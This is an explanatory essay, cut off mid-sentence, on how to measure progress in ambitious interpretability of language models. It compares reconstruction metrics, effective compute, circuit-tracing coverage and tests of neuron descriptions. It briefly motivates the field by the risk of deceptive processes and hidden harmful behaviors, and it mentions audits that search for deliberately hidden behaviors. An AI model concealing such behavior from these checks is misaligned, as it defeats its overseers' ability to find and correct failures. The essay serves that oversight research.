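# Standards for judging whether ambitious interpretability is making progress

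## What ambitious interpretability aims at and what progress would mean

Ambitious interpretability is research that tries to reverse-engineer neural networks until people understand fully, or almost fully, how they work. Most of it studies language models, the networks behind assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT. Engineers write the training procedure, but training sets the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, and nobody chooses what those numbers compute. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, quotes his co-founder Chris Olah's saying that these systems are "grown more than they are built". Amodei attributes many worries about AI to the resulting opacity, including the worry that a system might take harmful actions its makers never intended.

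Researchers disagree about whether ambitious interpretability is making progress, largely because they apply different standards of evidence. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) complain that different methods use incompatible metrics, and that papers often report hand-picked examples and leave out comparisons with simpler techniques. Judging a standard first requires knowing what kind of thing an interpretability result is.

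### From a sentence to an explanation

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Given the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model continues with "Austin". A person would work this out in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital. The model could produce "Austin" the same way, or it could have memorized a similar sentence during training.

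Claude 3.5 Haiku is a transformer, the design behind most current language models. It cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then adds to each vector in turn. Attention layers bring in information from earlier tokens, so that the vector at "is" can come to reflect "Dallas" and "capital". MLP layers (short for multi-layer perceptron) transform the vector at each position separately. Leaving out some rescaling, the vector after layer $\ell$ is

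$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\right),$$

where $h_0$ is the starting vector and the other terms are the outputs of the layers so far. After the last layer the model converts the sum at the final position into a probability for every possible next token. Any number or vector that a part of the network produces along the way is an activation.

The MLP layers contain neurons, hidden units that each output a single number. Most neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several concepts with no obvious connection. Interpretability would be fairly easy if each neuron instead had a high value exactly when the text concerned one concept, such as Texas. The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so must spread each concept over many of them. Barez and colleagues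 still class this as a hypothesis, since polysemantic neurons can arise without superposition.

Researchers therefore look for features, which are units or directions in activation space that they take to stand for one concept each. A direction is a fixed pattern across many numbers. Barez and colleagues add the condition that changing a feature should change the model's output. For example, a feature for the color blue should be active when blue comes up, and turning it up or down should change what the model outputs about blue things.

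One common tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features:

$$h \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i.$$

The directions $\phi_i$ are the same for every input, while the strengths $\alpha_i$ vary, and nearly all of them are zero on any one input. Training rewards both accurate reconstruction and using few features. These goals conflict, so in practice some of the activation goes unexplained. Training doesn't specify which concepts the SAE should find. After training, people (or other models) read the texts on which a feature is active and write a label for it.

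An SAE shows what is present at one point in the network, but not how the model got from there to its answer. To study that, researchers build a replacement model, a copy in which more interpretable approximations replace some parts. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained sparse features to reproduce the outputs of all the MLP layers and left the attention layers unchanged. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features. For a smaller, 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts, after they excluded tokens that the original predicted wrongly or too easily.

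To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues close this wide gap by adding the missing part of each activation back in as an "error node", which nobody can interpret, and by freezing the attention patterns. The corrected copy then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, though it may still compute that output differently.

Lindsey and colleagues used the replacement to draw a circuit for the Dallas prompt. A circuit is a set of components and connections that its discoverers say produces a particular behavior. In this one, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to activate features that promote the output "Austin". A shortcut from Dallas to Austin operates alongside this two-step path. Researchers produce such a diagram by simplifying a much larger graph. Ameisen and colleagues' pruning typically removes about nine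 tenths of the graph's nodes and reduces the behavior explained by a fifth. This often leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections, which researchers then group by hand.

So far this is a hypothesis about Claude 3.5 Haiku, drawn from a copy, and researchers have to intervene on the original model to test it. The basic method is ablation, which removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero, to its average, or to the value it takes on another input. This changes one term in the sum above, and every later layer computes from the altered total. A circuit is necessary for a behavior if ablating it breaks the behavior, and sufficient if the behavior survives when everything else is ablated.

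Lindsey and colleagues used a stronger intervention than ablation, setting features to a negative multiple of their normal value. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features, left the "say a capital" features largely unchanged, and made the model name other state capitals. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features from a matching prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

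That would be hard to explain if the model had only memorized the sentence. The swap is good evidence of faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches the model's computation. But this evidence covers little beyond the Texas step. For instance, because the method freezes the attention patterns, the circuit doesn't explain why the model drew on the word "Dallas".

### Full understanding or useful tools

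The OpenAI paper *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes the ambitious goal, which is to "reverse engineer neural networks and fully understand the algorithms they implement internally". Barez and colleagues report the argument for this goal, that partial understanding cannot rule out hidden failures or deceptive processes in future systems. A model might behave well in every test for bad reasons, and a researcher who understands a tenth of its workings cannot rule out that those reasons lie in the rest.

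It is unclear whether full understanding is possible. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Chris Potts of Stanford points out that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, and that biologists persist with systems that are much less convenient to study. He is right about access, since a researcher can record every activation and rerun any experiment. But the workings may still have no description short enough for a person to grasp. Gao and colleagues themselves accept that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

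Pragmatic interpretability starts from a safety problem and uses whatever works on it, inside the model or outside. Its typical tools take little effort to apply. A probe is a small classifier trained to detect one property, such as whether a statement is true, from a model's activations. Steering adds a chosen vector to the activations to shift behavior. Black-box methods use only the model's inputs and outputs, including its written reasoning. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, whose team at Google DeepMind moved away from ambitious work, describes a case in which taking the difference between the activations on one pair of prompts and subtracting it worked, while near-complete reverse engineering did not help. A pragmatic researcher would count that as a success even if nobody ever learned what the subtracted vector consists of, whereas an ambitious researcher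 would consider it, at best, a starting point.

Some researchers are dissatisfied with both goals. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* criticizes the pragmatic approach for neglecting how parts combine and calls the ambitious one "very indirect and potentially impossible". It proposes training AI assistants on tasks that require knowledge of a network's internals, such as predicting the results of interventions.

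### Four claims behind one phrase

When someone asserts that ambitious interpretability is "gaining traction", they may mean any of these:

- Full understanding is near.
- Understanding is growing, from whatever low base.
- The methods are already useful for something people want done.
- The approach deserves more investment than it gets.

These can easily diverge, as Gao and colleagues' own work shows. They trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero, down to about one nonzero weight in a thousand, so that each neuron had only a few connections. They then searched for the smallest part of the network that could still do a given task. For the task of closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, they found a circuit with 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron is active on any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double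 marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first signal to locate the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where it determines the output. Fixing every other node at its average value leaves performance on the task intact, while removing the circuit's nodes ruins it.

This is among the most complete explanations of language-model behavior, and it strongly supports the claim that understanding is growing. Across 20 tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary "dense" models of similar ability. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) later reported that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in such models can be understood individually, which is not true of dense models.

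None of this brings researchers close to fully understanding a frontier model. Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times the computing power of dense models with comparable ability, and Gao and colleagues write that using their method to interpret frontier models fully will be infeasible. They examined three circuits by hand, chosen because they seemed simple, and each took a researcher about a day. The circuit for closing quotation marks also doesn't solve a practical problem.

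Whether this work justifies more investment depends on things the experiment did not measure. Gao and colleagues hope that small, readable models share recurring patterns with large ones, so that researchers would know what to look for in the large ones. They have preliminary evidence of a link. They trained a sparse model to track a dense one, then changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and applied the corresponding change to the dense model. This sharply raised the dense model's probability of a single quotation mark. Someone who finds this promising can favor more funding while agreeing that the method is useless today, and someone who admires the circuit can still oppose the funding because they think AI systems are improving too fast for such slow work to matter.

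Nanda's example runs the other way. Subtracting one activation difference was useful, and it added almost nothing to anyone's understanding of the model.

### Candidate standards

A standard, in this debate, is a test that a result must pass to count as evidence of progress. Six are in play.

- Share of performance or behavior explained: keep only the parts that the explanation covers and measure how well the model still does.
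- Accurate descriptions: the label "Texas" should let a reader predict, on new text, when the feature will be active.
- Interventions that work as predicted: switching Texas for California should produce Sacramento.
- Confirmed new predictions: the explanation should imply something about the model's behavior that nobody had yet checked, and the check should bear it out.
- Success in audits: in an auditing task, investigators must find a behavior that someone deliberately hid in a model.
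- Advantage over simple methods: the technique should beat a baseline, meaning a simpler method such as a probe or a prompt.

Audits and comparisons with baselines mostly measure usefulness. The other tests measure understanding, but only the share explained directly indicates how much is left to understand. Lindsey and colleagues give a rough figure of this kind, reporting "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They add that even the successful cases capture a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. No test on the list can settle whether to invest in this work, because that also depends on what else the same researchers could be doing.

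Barez and colleagues propose a framework that overlaps with this list and adds stability, meaning that a finding should hold when the random seed changes or the prompt is reworded. It is better to require stability under every standard than to count it as a sign of progress, because a method can return the same wrong answer every time.

### What a good standard must do

A standard has to rule out bad explanations, and some natural tests don't. One such test is whether the explanation reproduces the model's output on a given prompt. The corrected replacement model passes by construction, even if its features are meaningless, because the error nodes carry everything the features miss. Intervention tests can have a similar problem. Lindsey and colleagues note that, in part of the network, their procedure guarantees that an intervention's effects agree with the circuit, so they put most weight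 on changes in the model's actual output. Barez and colleagues recommend a simple safeguard, which is to run the same test on an equal number of randomly chosen components. If those score nearly as well, passing the test is weak evidence for the explanation.

A standard for progress also has to allow for degrees of understanding. The answer to "Do we fully understand this model?" is no for every large language model, as it was before any of this work existed, so the question can't measure improvement. Proponents of ambitious interpretability therefore want to begin with loose metrics and tighten them as methods improve. One such metric is the size of the circuit needed to reach a fixed level of performance, though Gao and colleagues note that size is only a proxy, because a small circuit can still be very hard to understand.

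Finally, a standard should be hard to satisfy by tuning to the test. Gao and colleagues search for small circuits by minimizing task error while holding every discarded node at its average value. Low error under that same treatment is therefore partly a product of the search. They accept that full confidence would take a stricter test like causal scrubbing, which swaps in activations from other inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent. Researchers can also tune unintentionally, by choosing the prompts that work or adjusting labels after seeing the results. Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groupings before measuring any intervention, but they chose which prompts to present based on what had worked.

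Allowing degrees makes this last requirement harder to meet. When a score rises smoothly with better explanations, an optimizer or a research team can also raise it without improving the explanation. New predictions are harder to game, provided the researcher commits to them before running the model.

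## How much of a model's performance an explanation preserves

The most direct way to measure how much of a model an explanation captures is to replace part of the model with the explanation and see how much worse the model performs. With a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a researcher runs the model up to the layer the SAE describes, replaces the real activations with the SAE's reconstruction, and runs the later layers without whatever the SAE's features failed to capture. If the model still predicts text as well as before, the features carry everything the later layers need.

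Researchers usually measure the damage in loss, the average of $-\log p$ over many tokens, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A lower loss is better. A loss of 2.0 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14% for the right token, and a loss of 2.5 to about 8%.

A rise of half a point is hard to judge on its own, so many papers rescale it. They run the model a third time with zeros in place of the activations (zero-ablation), which destroys most of its ability, and compute

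$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{replaced}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{original}}}.$$

A score of 100% means the replacement doesn't increase the loss, and 0% means it is no better than zeros. Suppose the loss is 12.0 with zeros, 2.5 with the replacement and 2.0 for the original model. Then the replacement recovers 9.5 of the 10 points, or 95%.

### What the missing 5% costs

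The same damage looks very different when expressed in computing power. As developers train models with more compute, the loss falls along a fairly regular curve, known as a scaling law. Take this one as an illustration:

$$L(C) = 1.7 + A\,C^{-0.15}.$$

Here $C$ is the training compute, $A$ is a constant that will cancel out, and 1.7 is the irreducible loss, which no amount of compute removes because text is never fully predictable. The original model is 0.3 above this floor and the model with the replacement is 0.8 above it, so

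$$\frac{C_{\text{original}}}{C_{\text{effective}}} = \left(\frac{2.5-1.7}{2.0-1.7}\right)^{1/0.15} \approx 690.$$

With 95% of its loss recovered, the model predicts text about as well as one trained with 1/690 of the compute. This smaller amount is the first model's effective compute.

The two figures differ so much because they measure the same half point against different things. Loss recovered measures it against the ten points between a working model and a destroyed one. A loss of 12.0 is about what random guessing among 160,000 tokens would give, and even a very crude language model does much better. Effective compute measures the half point by the compute needed to gain it. Under this scaling law, halving the distance to the floor takes about 100 times as much compute, so the last few tenths take by far the most. For a weak model whose loss went from 4.5 to 5.0, the same half point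 would mean only a threefold reduction in compute, yet loss recovered would be slightly lower, at 93%.

In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a page of short posts, the interpretability researcher argues that this misleads people outside the field. By his estimate, inserting one of the best SAEs then available at a single layer usually left a model performing like one trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the compute. Studying circuits requires SAEs at several layers at once, which could reduce performance further. Bushnaq considers loss recovered the worst of the common metrics because papers don't always report the original loss and the zero baseline, which readers need to interpret it. If zeroing the activations in the example had raised the loss only to 4.0, the same replacement would have recovered 75%.

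The best result Bushnaq knew of came from *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2025). A team at OpenAI trained an SAE with 16 million features on activations from GPT-4. Inserting this SAE into GPT-4 raises its loss to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute, as *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also notes.

Leo Gao, who led both that work and the later study of weight-sparse transformers, replied that he basically agreed. He favors effective compute and thinks that loss recovered with a zero baseline gives "misleadingly big numbers". But he added that it also matters whether people can state necessary and sufficient conditions for each feature to be active, and that progress would mean improving either this or reconstruction without making the other worse.

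A preservation score is meaningful only if the explanation is also simpler than what it replaces. As Bushnaq points out, anyone can get perfect reconstruction by keeping the network's own neurons, but this explains nothing.

Effective compute has problems too. It depends heavily on the scaling law, so assuming an irreducible loss of 1.5 instead of 1.7 changes the 690 in the example to about 100. Another participant in the discussion objected that the right curve is usually hard to find, and preferred to report the plain change in loss. The damaged model also isn't really equivalent to a smaller one, since it may have lost different abilities. Participants suggested finding out how it is worse by comparing scores by subject on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam for language models, or just by talking to it.

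Still, effective compute is the better choice for the main measure, if treated as an order-of-magnitude estimate. It doesn't depend on an arbitrary baseline, and it shows when an explanation has lost the part of a model's performance that takes the most compute to gain.

### Percent of what?

"We explain 80% of the model" is meaningless without specifying what the 80% is a percentage of. It could be the loss, the variance of the activations, the tokens on which the original model and its replacement agree, the prompts on which a method gives a useful answer, or the behaviors the method accounts for. These percentages can differ widely.

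Variance is the easiest to measure, because it requires no further run of the model. If $y$ is a layer's real output, $\hat y$ its reconstruction and $\bar y$ its average, the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert y-\hat y\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert y-\bar y\rVert^2}.$$

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) treats all variation in the activations alike, whether or not later layers use it. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, show how much this matters. A transcoder is a sparse approximation of an MLP layer that predicts the layer's output from its input. As an alternative, they kept only the most active neurons in each MLP layer of Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model. On its own, this gave an FVU above 1, which is worse than predicting the average output every time.

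They then trained a single linear map to correct the output of the pruned layer. With this correction, the model's predictions were closer to the original's than they were with transcoders, as measured by KL divergence, a standard way to quantify how far one probability distribution is from another. The FVU remained much higher than the transcoders'. Adding more learned terms lowered the FVU but didn't improve the predictions.

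The pruned neurons therefore preserve the model's output better than the transcoders do, but explain less variance. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders capture is irrelevant to the model's behavior. The comparison was not quite even, because they trained the correction partly on KL divergence itself, while developers usually train transcoders only to reconstruct. But this difference in training does not easily explain why the extra terms improved only the variance explained. A paper that reports only variance explained may be reporting progress on something the model doesn't use.

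Counting the tokens on which the two models agree avoids this problem because it compares their outputs. But it covers only the most likely token, which may be easy to reproduce. In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) searched for the part of a model, of any given size, that best approximates the full model's output. A small part, mostly in the early layers, was enough to reproduce the few most likely tokens. Two models can also agree on the top token when one gives it a probability of 90% and the other 30%.

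The choice of text matters at least as much. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory* (2026) reports that a replacement model agreed with its original, a model of 0.6 billion parameters, on 98.7% of tokens. For the replacement that Ameisen and colleagues built for their 18-layer model, the figure was 50%. The 98.7% comes from sets of 50 prompts for particular tasks, and the 50% from varied text with easy tokens removed, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that the newer transcoders are better. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory* treats its figure as ruling out poor transcoders as the reason a certain kind of circuit did not turn up in the small model, but top-token agreement is weak evidence for that.

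Averages of any kind also hide rare behavior. Suppose a model behaves dangerously on one token in 10,000, and the replacement doesn't reproduce this behavior at all, which raises the loss on those tokens from 2 to 12. The average loss rises by 0.001. Loss recovered is still 99.99%, and effective compute falls by only about 2%. The better metric doesn't help, because both are calculated from the same average. A commenter on Bushnaq's page makes a related point about KL divergence, which is that destroying 95% of GPT-4's circuits might change its output only modestly, because the remaining 5% might handle most of the common cases.

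Counting the behaviors an explanation covers would avoid this problem, but no one has a complete list of a model's behaviors. For now, explanations are mostly judged on one behavior at a time. For example, the 12-node circuit for closing quotation marks preserves performance on that task, so it explains nearly all of one behavior but a negligible share of what the model does.

### How circuit tracing covers a model

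Circuit tracing, the method behind the Dallas diagram, replaces all the MLP layers together, which is harder than inserting one SAE. The replacement is a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the vector entering one MLP layer and can then contribute to the output of that layer and of every later one. If $x^\ell$ is the vector entering layer $\ell$, the strengths of that layer's features and the reconstructed MLP output are

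$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\!\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^\ell\right), \qquad \hat y^\ell = \sum_{k\le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{k\to\ell}\,a^{k}.$$

The $W$ terms are learned matrices, and JumpReLU sets to zero every feature whose value falls below a threshold. Training minimizes the squared error of $\hat y^\ell$, summed over all layers, plus a penalty for active features. In the largest versions, an average of 235 of 30 million features were active on each token for Claude 3.5 Haiku, and 88 of 10 million for the 18-layer model.

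Letting features write to many layers makes the resulting circuits shorter. Given the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders, one for each layer, produced a seven-step chain made up only of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version merged them all into features at layer 1. The merged circuit is easier to read, but it may be less faithful. Ameisen and colleagues saw signs that Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other from layer to layer, and if the original model does this too, their method cannot show it.

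The transcoder's reconstruction error was about 11.5% for the 18-layer model and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Next-token agreement was only 50%, lower than an 11.5% error might suggest, because errors compound. When the replacement runs by itself, each layer's features receive inputs already distorted by earlier errors, and the transcoder never saw such inputs in training. The filter on the test text also lowers the agreement figure, since agreement would presumably be higher on the easy tokens that Ameisen and colleagues left out.

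Adding the error nodes for a single prompt guarantees agreement with the model, so two scores instead measure how much of the influence in the graph comes from features and how much from error nodes. Completeness is the share of the inputs to the important nodes that comes from something other than an error node, which gives partial credit for nodes that are only partly explained. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that can be traced back to the words of the prompt without passing through an error node.

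On the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone", the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. Ordinary transcoders with the same number of features scored 0.78 and 0.37. The methods differ much more on replacement because small gaps at each step compound along a path, and ordinary transcoders tend to produce longer paths. If features supply 80% of the influence at every step, only about half remains after three steps.

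These scores describe graphs that are still too big to read. For one prompt about an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness of 0.87. Default pruning reduced the graph to 55 nodes and its completeness to 0.70, and harsher pruning reduced them to 27 nodes and 0.58. The diagrams in the papers are simpler still. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately did not score them, because the diagrams leave out parts that are necessary but dull, such as features representing that the prompt is about math. This is a reasonable way to draw a diagram, but it means that no coverage figure applies to the explanation most readers see.

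Error nodes can also be concentrated in the part of the computation that researchers most want to explain. An error node influences other nodes but has no inputs, so tracing stops there. Ameisen and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku's refusal of a malware request written in scrambled spelling. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could see features related to refusal but could not trace what had activated them. The transcoder reconstructed the prompt poorly because it was unusual, and unusual prompts are often the ones that matter for safety.

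The frozen attention patterns are a different kind of gap, because the scores don't account for them. When asked which year World War II ended, with 1945 as option B, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "B". The graph traces this answer to a feature that is active on the correct option, but doesn't show how the model determined that the option was correct. A graph could therefore have no error nodes and still omit the step it was meant to explain. Ameisen and colleagues write that this makes their graphs "essentially useless" for many prompts.

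The most sobering figure comes from Lindsey and colleagues, who report "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of their prompts. This is an informal estimate, which they say is difficult to quantify precisely, and it depends on which prompts they tried and what satisfied them. The share also varies by behavior. In their study of rhyming poems, they found features for a planned rhyme word in about half the poems they examined. Though vague, the quarter is closer to the ordinary meaning of "explained" than any of the more exact numbers, because it is the only one that depends on whether a person learned anything.

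### Coverage figures from 2026

Later work has produced comparable numbers for models that anyone can download. *CLT-Forge* (2026) is a software library for training cross-layer transcoders. Its transcoders explain 70–80% of the variance on GPT-2 and on Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta. The same transcoders score about 0.8 for replacement and 0.95 for completeness, so a summary could give the result as "70%" or "95%" depending on the metric used.

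*Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) presents a transcoder for Qwen3-8B-Base, Alibaba's eight-billion-parameter model. Earlier designs that fix the number of active features give every layer the same number. This one fixes only the total, at 360 per token, and learns during training how to distribute it over the 36 layers. The transcoder left 27.1% of the variance unexplained, compared with 32.2% for a version of the older JumpReLU design that used 452 features per token.

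| Work | Model | Reconstruction error | Active features per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues | 18-layer research model | 11.5% | 88 |
| Ameisen and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 21.7% | 235 |
| *CLT-Forge* | GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B | 20–30% | not stated |
| Zhuo and colleagues | Qwen3-8B-Base | 27.1% | 360 |

The table doesn't show that the field went backwards, because the models and training texts differ. Zhuo and colleagues also had about 1.2 million features in total, against 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, and they excluded tokens with extreme activations, nearly all of them the first token of a text. But neither 2026 figure supersedes those of March 2025. The survey by Barez and colleagues, also from November 2026, still gives the roughly 50% agreement as the result for a full replacement.

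The average of 27.1% is misleading because the unexplained share varies widely between layers. Zhuo and colleagues report that, when each layer had the same number of active features, the share was 5–12% in the first few layers, under 4% in the last, and over 40% in layers 15 to 19, where the new method reduced it by less than two percentage points. Features in the middle of a model tend to be more abstract, while those near the ends mostly concern particular input or output words, so the transcoder is weakest roughly where one would expect the reasoning to be.

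There has been more progress on attention. Neuronpedia (2026), a website that hosts interpretability tools, announced a circuit tracer that covers attention as well as MLP layers. This addresses the gap in the World War II example, which a lower reconstruction error would not have narrowed.

### What a partial score is good for

Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind has raised the more basic objection that nobody could say what a lower but non-zero reconstruction error meant, how low it had to be, or what an SAE with that error could do. Perfect reconstruction would be ideal but seems unrealistic. The team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and found designs that improved the usual scores, such as the loss recovered with a given number of active features, but now considers this a tactical mistake. It thinks it learned far more from trying SAEs on concrete tasks, where the results were often disappointing.

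In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, the curve fitted to the error of GPT-4 SAEs levels off at 0.09. If that trend holds, more compute alone would never bring the error to zero.

Ameisen and colleagues defend a more modest use of such scores. They call them "a useful guide" for tracking improvements in training and for spotting the prompts on which their method does poorly, rather than quantities to maximize for their own sake. The work of Zhuo and colleagues is a fair example. Zhuo and colleagues saw from the error by layer where the older designs were failing and moved features there, and the graphs for individual prompts improved on both completeness and replacement. They could prefer an error of 27% to one of 32% on the same model and text without knowing what an error of 27% means.

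This defense works for comparing methods if the score tracks something the model uses. Shabalin and Piotrowski's experiment with pruned neurons shows that variance explained doesn't always do that, so a team could spend a year improving it with little benefit. A team can reduce that risk by also checking its progress on the model's output.

The defense leaves open how low the error has to be, which depends on what the explanation is for. Effective compute helps interpret a non-zero error, but only in terms of average performance. Ruling out hidden failures requires an extremely low error. In the worked example, the replacement that recovers 95% of the loss leaves half a point unexplained. The dangerous behavior on one token in 10,000 accounts for only a thousandth of a point, so the unexplained part could include 500 behaviors like it.

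## Whether short descriptions predict what a model's neurons do

Keeping a network's own neurons preserves its performance perfectly but, as Bushnaq noted, explains nothing. A short, accurate description of each neuron would explain a great deal. In autumn 2026, researchers at the AI company Goodfire argued that most neurons can be described this way. Much of the field had given up on neurons years earlier, and other researchers soon tested or disputed the claim. How well the claim holds up depends on what a description must do to count as accurate.

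### Three tests of a description

The weakest common test is detection. A researcher collects passages on which a unit (a neuron or a feature) is strongly active and mixes them with passages on which it is not. A judge, usually another language model, uses the description to predict which passages strongly activate the unit. The score is the share of correct predictions.

Simulation is a harder task in which the judge predicts the unit's activation on every token. The researcher then compares the predictions with the real values, for example by computing their correlation. A correlation of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly as the real values do, and 0 means the two have no linear relationship.

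In the hardest test, researchers replace the model's real activations with the ones predicted from the descriptions, run the later layers on them, and measure how much worse the output gets. The research group EleutherAI argues in *generating text using nl to simulate activations* that if the descriptions captured everything that mattered, the model should behave almost exactly as before, and in the limit researchers could rewrite the whole model in words.

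Suppose a neuron is active on words that come just before the name of a mountain, such as "Mount", and makes mountain names more likely as the next token. Someone sees that the passages on which it is most active are all about mountains and labels it "mountains". In a detection test with 50 of these passages and 50 random ones, the judge correctly picks all 50 and wrongly picks one random passage that mentions the Alps, so the description scores 99%.

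The same description does badly at simulation:

| Token | They | climbed | Mount | Fuji | before | dawn | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Simulated from "mountains" | 0 | 0 | 3 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The judge reasonably gives its highest value to "Fuji", but the correlation is only 0.17. Running the model on these values would do real harm to its predictions. After "Mount", where the next word should be a mountain name, the neuron would push the model toward one only a third as strongly as usual. After "Fuji", it would push at full strength toward a second mountain name, although the next word is "before". Setting the neuron to zero might well do less damage.

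The detection test missed the error because the comparison passages were random. Passages that mention mountains without a word like "Mount" would have exposed it.

Something similar seems to happen in practice. *Can We Partially Rewrite Transformers in Natural Language?*, also from EleutherAI, reports an attempt at the hardest test on a sparse version of one MLP layer. A language model predicted each unit's activation from its description and the surrounding text. This hurt the model's loss by an amount statistically similar to replacing the layer's output with zeros, so about 0% of the loss was recovered. An SAE gave similar results.

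The descriptions may be only part of the problem, since an SAE loses information before anyone describes its features. Neurons avoid this loss because they are parts of the model itself and don't need to be reconstructed. This is a good reason to prefer neurons if people can describe them.

### The claim that networks are "already clean"

The case against explaining models neuron by neuron began with image models. InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, had a neuron that was active on both cat faces and the fronts of cars. If superposition caused this, the grouping was arbitrary and no short description could cover it.

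The first figures for language models were just as discouraging. In 2023 Anthropic researchers rated neurons in a small one-layer model on a 14-point scale. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. That year an OpenAI project that automated the work found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

Nick Cammarata, who started that OpenAI project and now works at Goodfire, revisited these figures in October 2026 in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay he calls informal and "a working hypothesis". He thinks researchers, including himself, misread the early evidence. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting, he now thinks the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share.

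He attributes the uninterpretable neurons in the rest of InceptionV1 to its architecture. When he first studied the network, almost no neuron in its last layer made sense to him. After ordinary architectural improvements, with size and training data unchanged, he counts 99–100% of that layer's neurons as easily interpretable. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If superposition were the cause, with unrelated concepts sharing neurons because there were too few, the small versions should have mixed unrelated concepts the most. He reports that their neurons instead covered broader concepts, so that one neuron handled many kinds of car. This is the best evidence in the essay, because superposition predicts a different result. But it concerns an image network, and he judged for himself which neurons were interpretable.

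Cammarata's estimate for Qwen3-32B, a language model from Alibaba, drew the most attention. A neuron can have positive or negative values, and he counts each sign separately, as a "pole". From preliminary audits, he estimates that roughly 90% of the model's poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters.

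The 1.7% and 90% figures come from different models and different criteria, so they don't show a fiftyfold improvement. The 90% figure also depends on several choices, which Cammarata describes in a note. The most important is how weak an activation to include. A neuron for Donald Trump is also weakly active on MAGA hats and on people connected to him, and a neuron for the Titanic is weakly active on other voyages and on steam engines. If only strong activations count, more neurons appear to have a single job. In small samples of these activations, Cammarata puts the share of neurons that are not arbitrary mixtures at closer to 97%. The result also depends on whether the cutoff is a percentile or a fraction of the neuron's maximum, and on what the person counting considers to be one thing.

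Some neurons seem to have extra functions only because their descriptions are wrong. The tool Cammarata used relied only on the text before a token, so it missed that the Titanic neuron often detects that "boat" comes next. This is much the same error as labeling the "Mount" neuron "mountains".

He explains most of the remaining oddities by what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron develops new triggers from existing ones during training. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". This history is plausible and makes the grouping less arbitrary, but it doesn't help much with prediction. Someone who knew only that the neuron detected "iy" would not have guessed "do it yourself", and a clever enough person can find a connection between almost any two things afterward. A description that lists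 both triggers would pass the tests whether or not they belong together.

*NeuronScope* (2026) treats the texts that strongly activate a neuron as a mixture of $K$ groups and describes each group separately. Any neuron can be described this way if $K$ is large enough, so a fair test should limit the total length of the descriptions.

Cammarata would probably accept much of this. He writes that a single cleanliness score isn't very important and that he kept a rough number in the essay because early reviewers felt unanchored without one.

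### What Goodfire measured

The companion paper of November 10, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), is much more precise. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In such a model, each MLP layer consists of many small MLPs, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. A shared expert runs on every token.

A neuron in one of these MLPs multiplies two numbers, both of which it computes from the incoming vector $x$:

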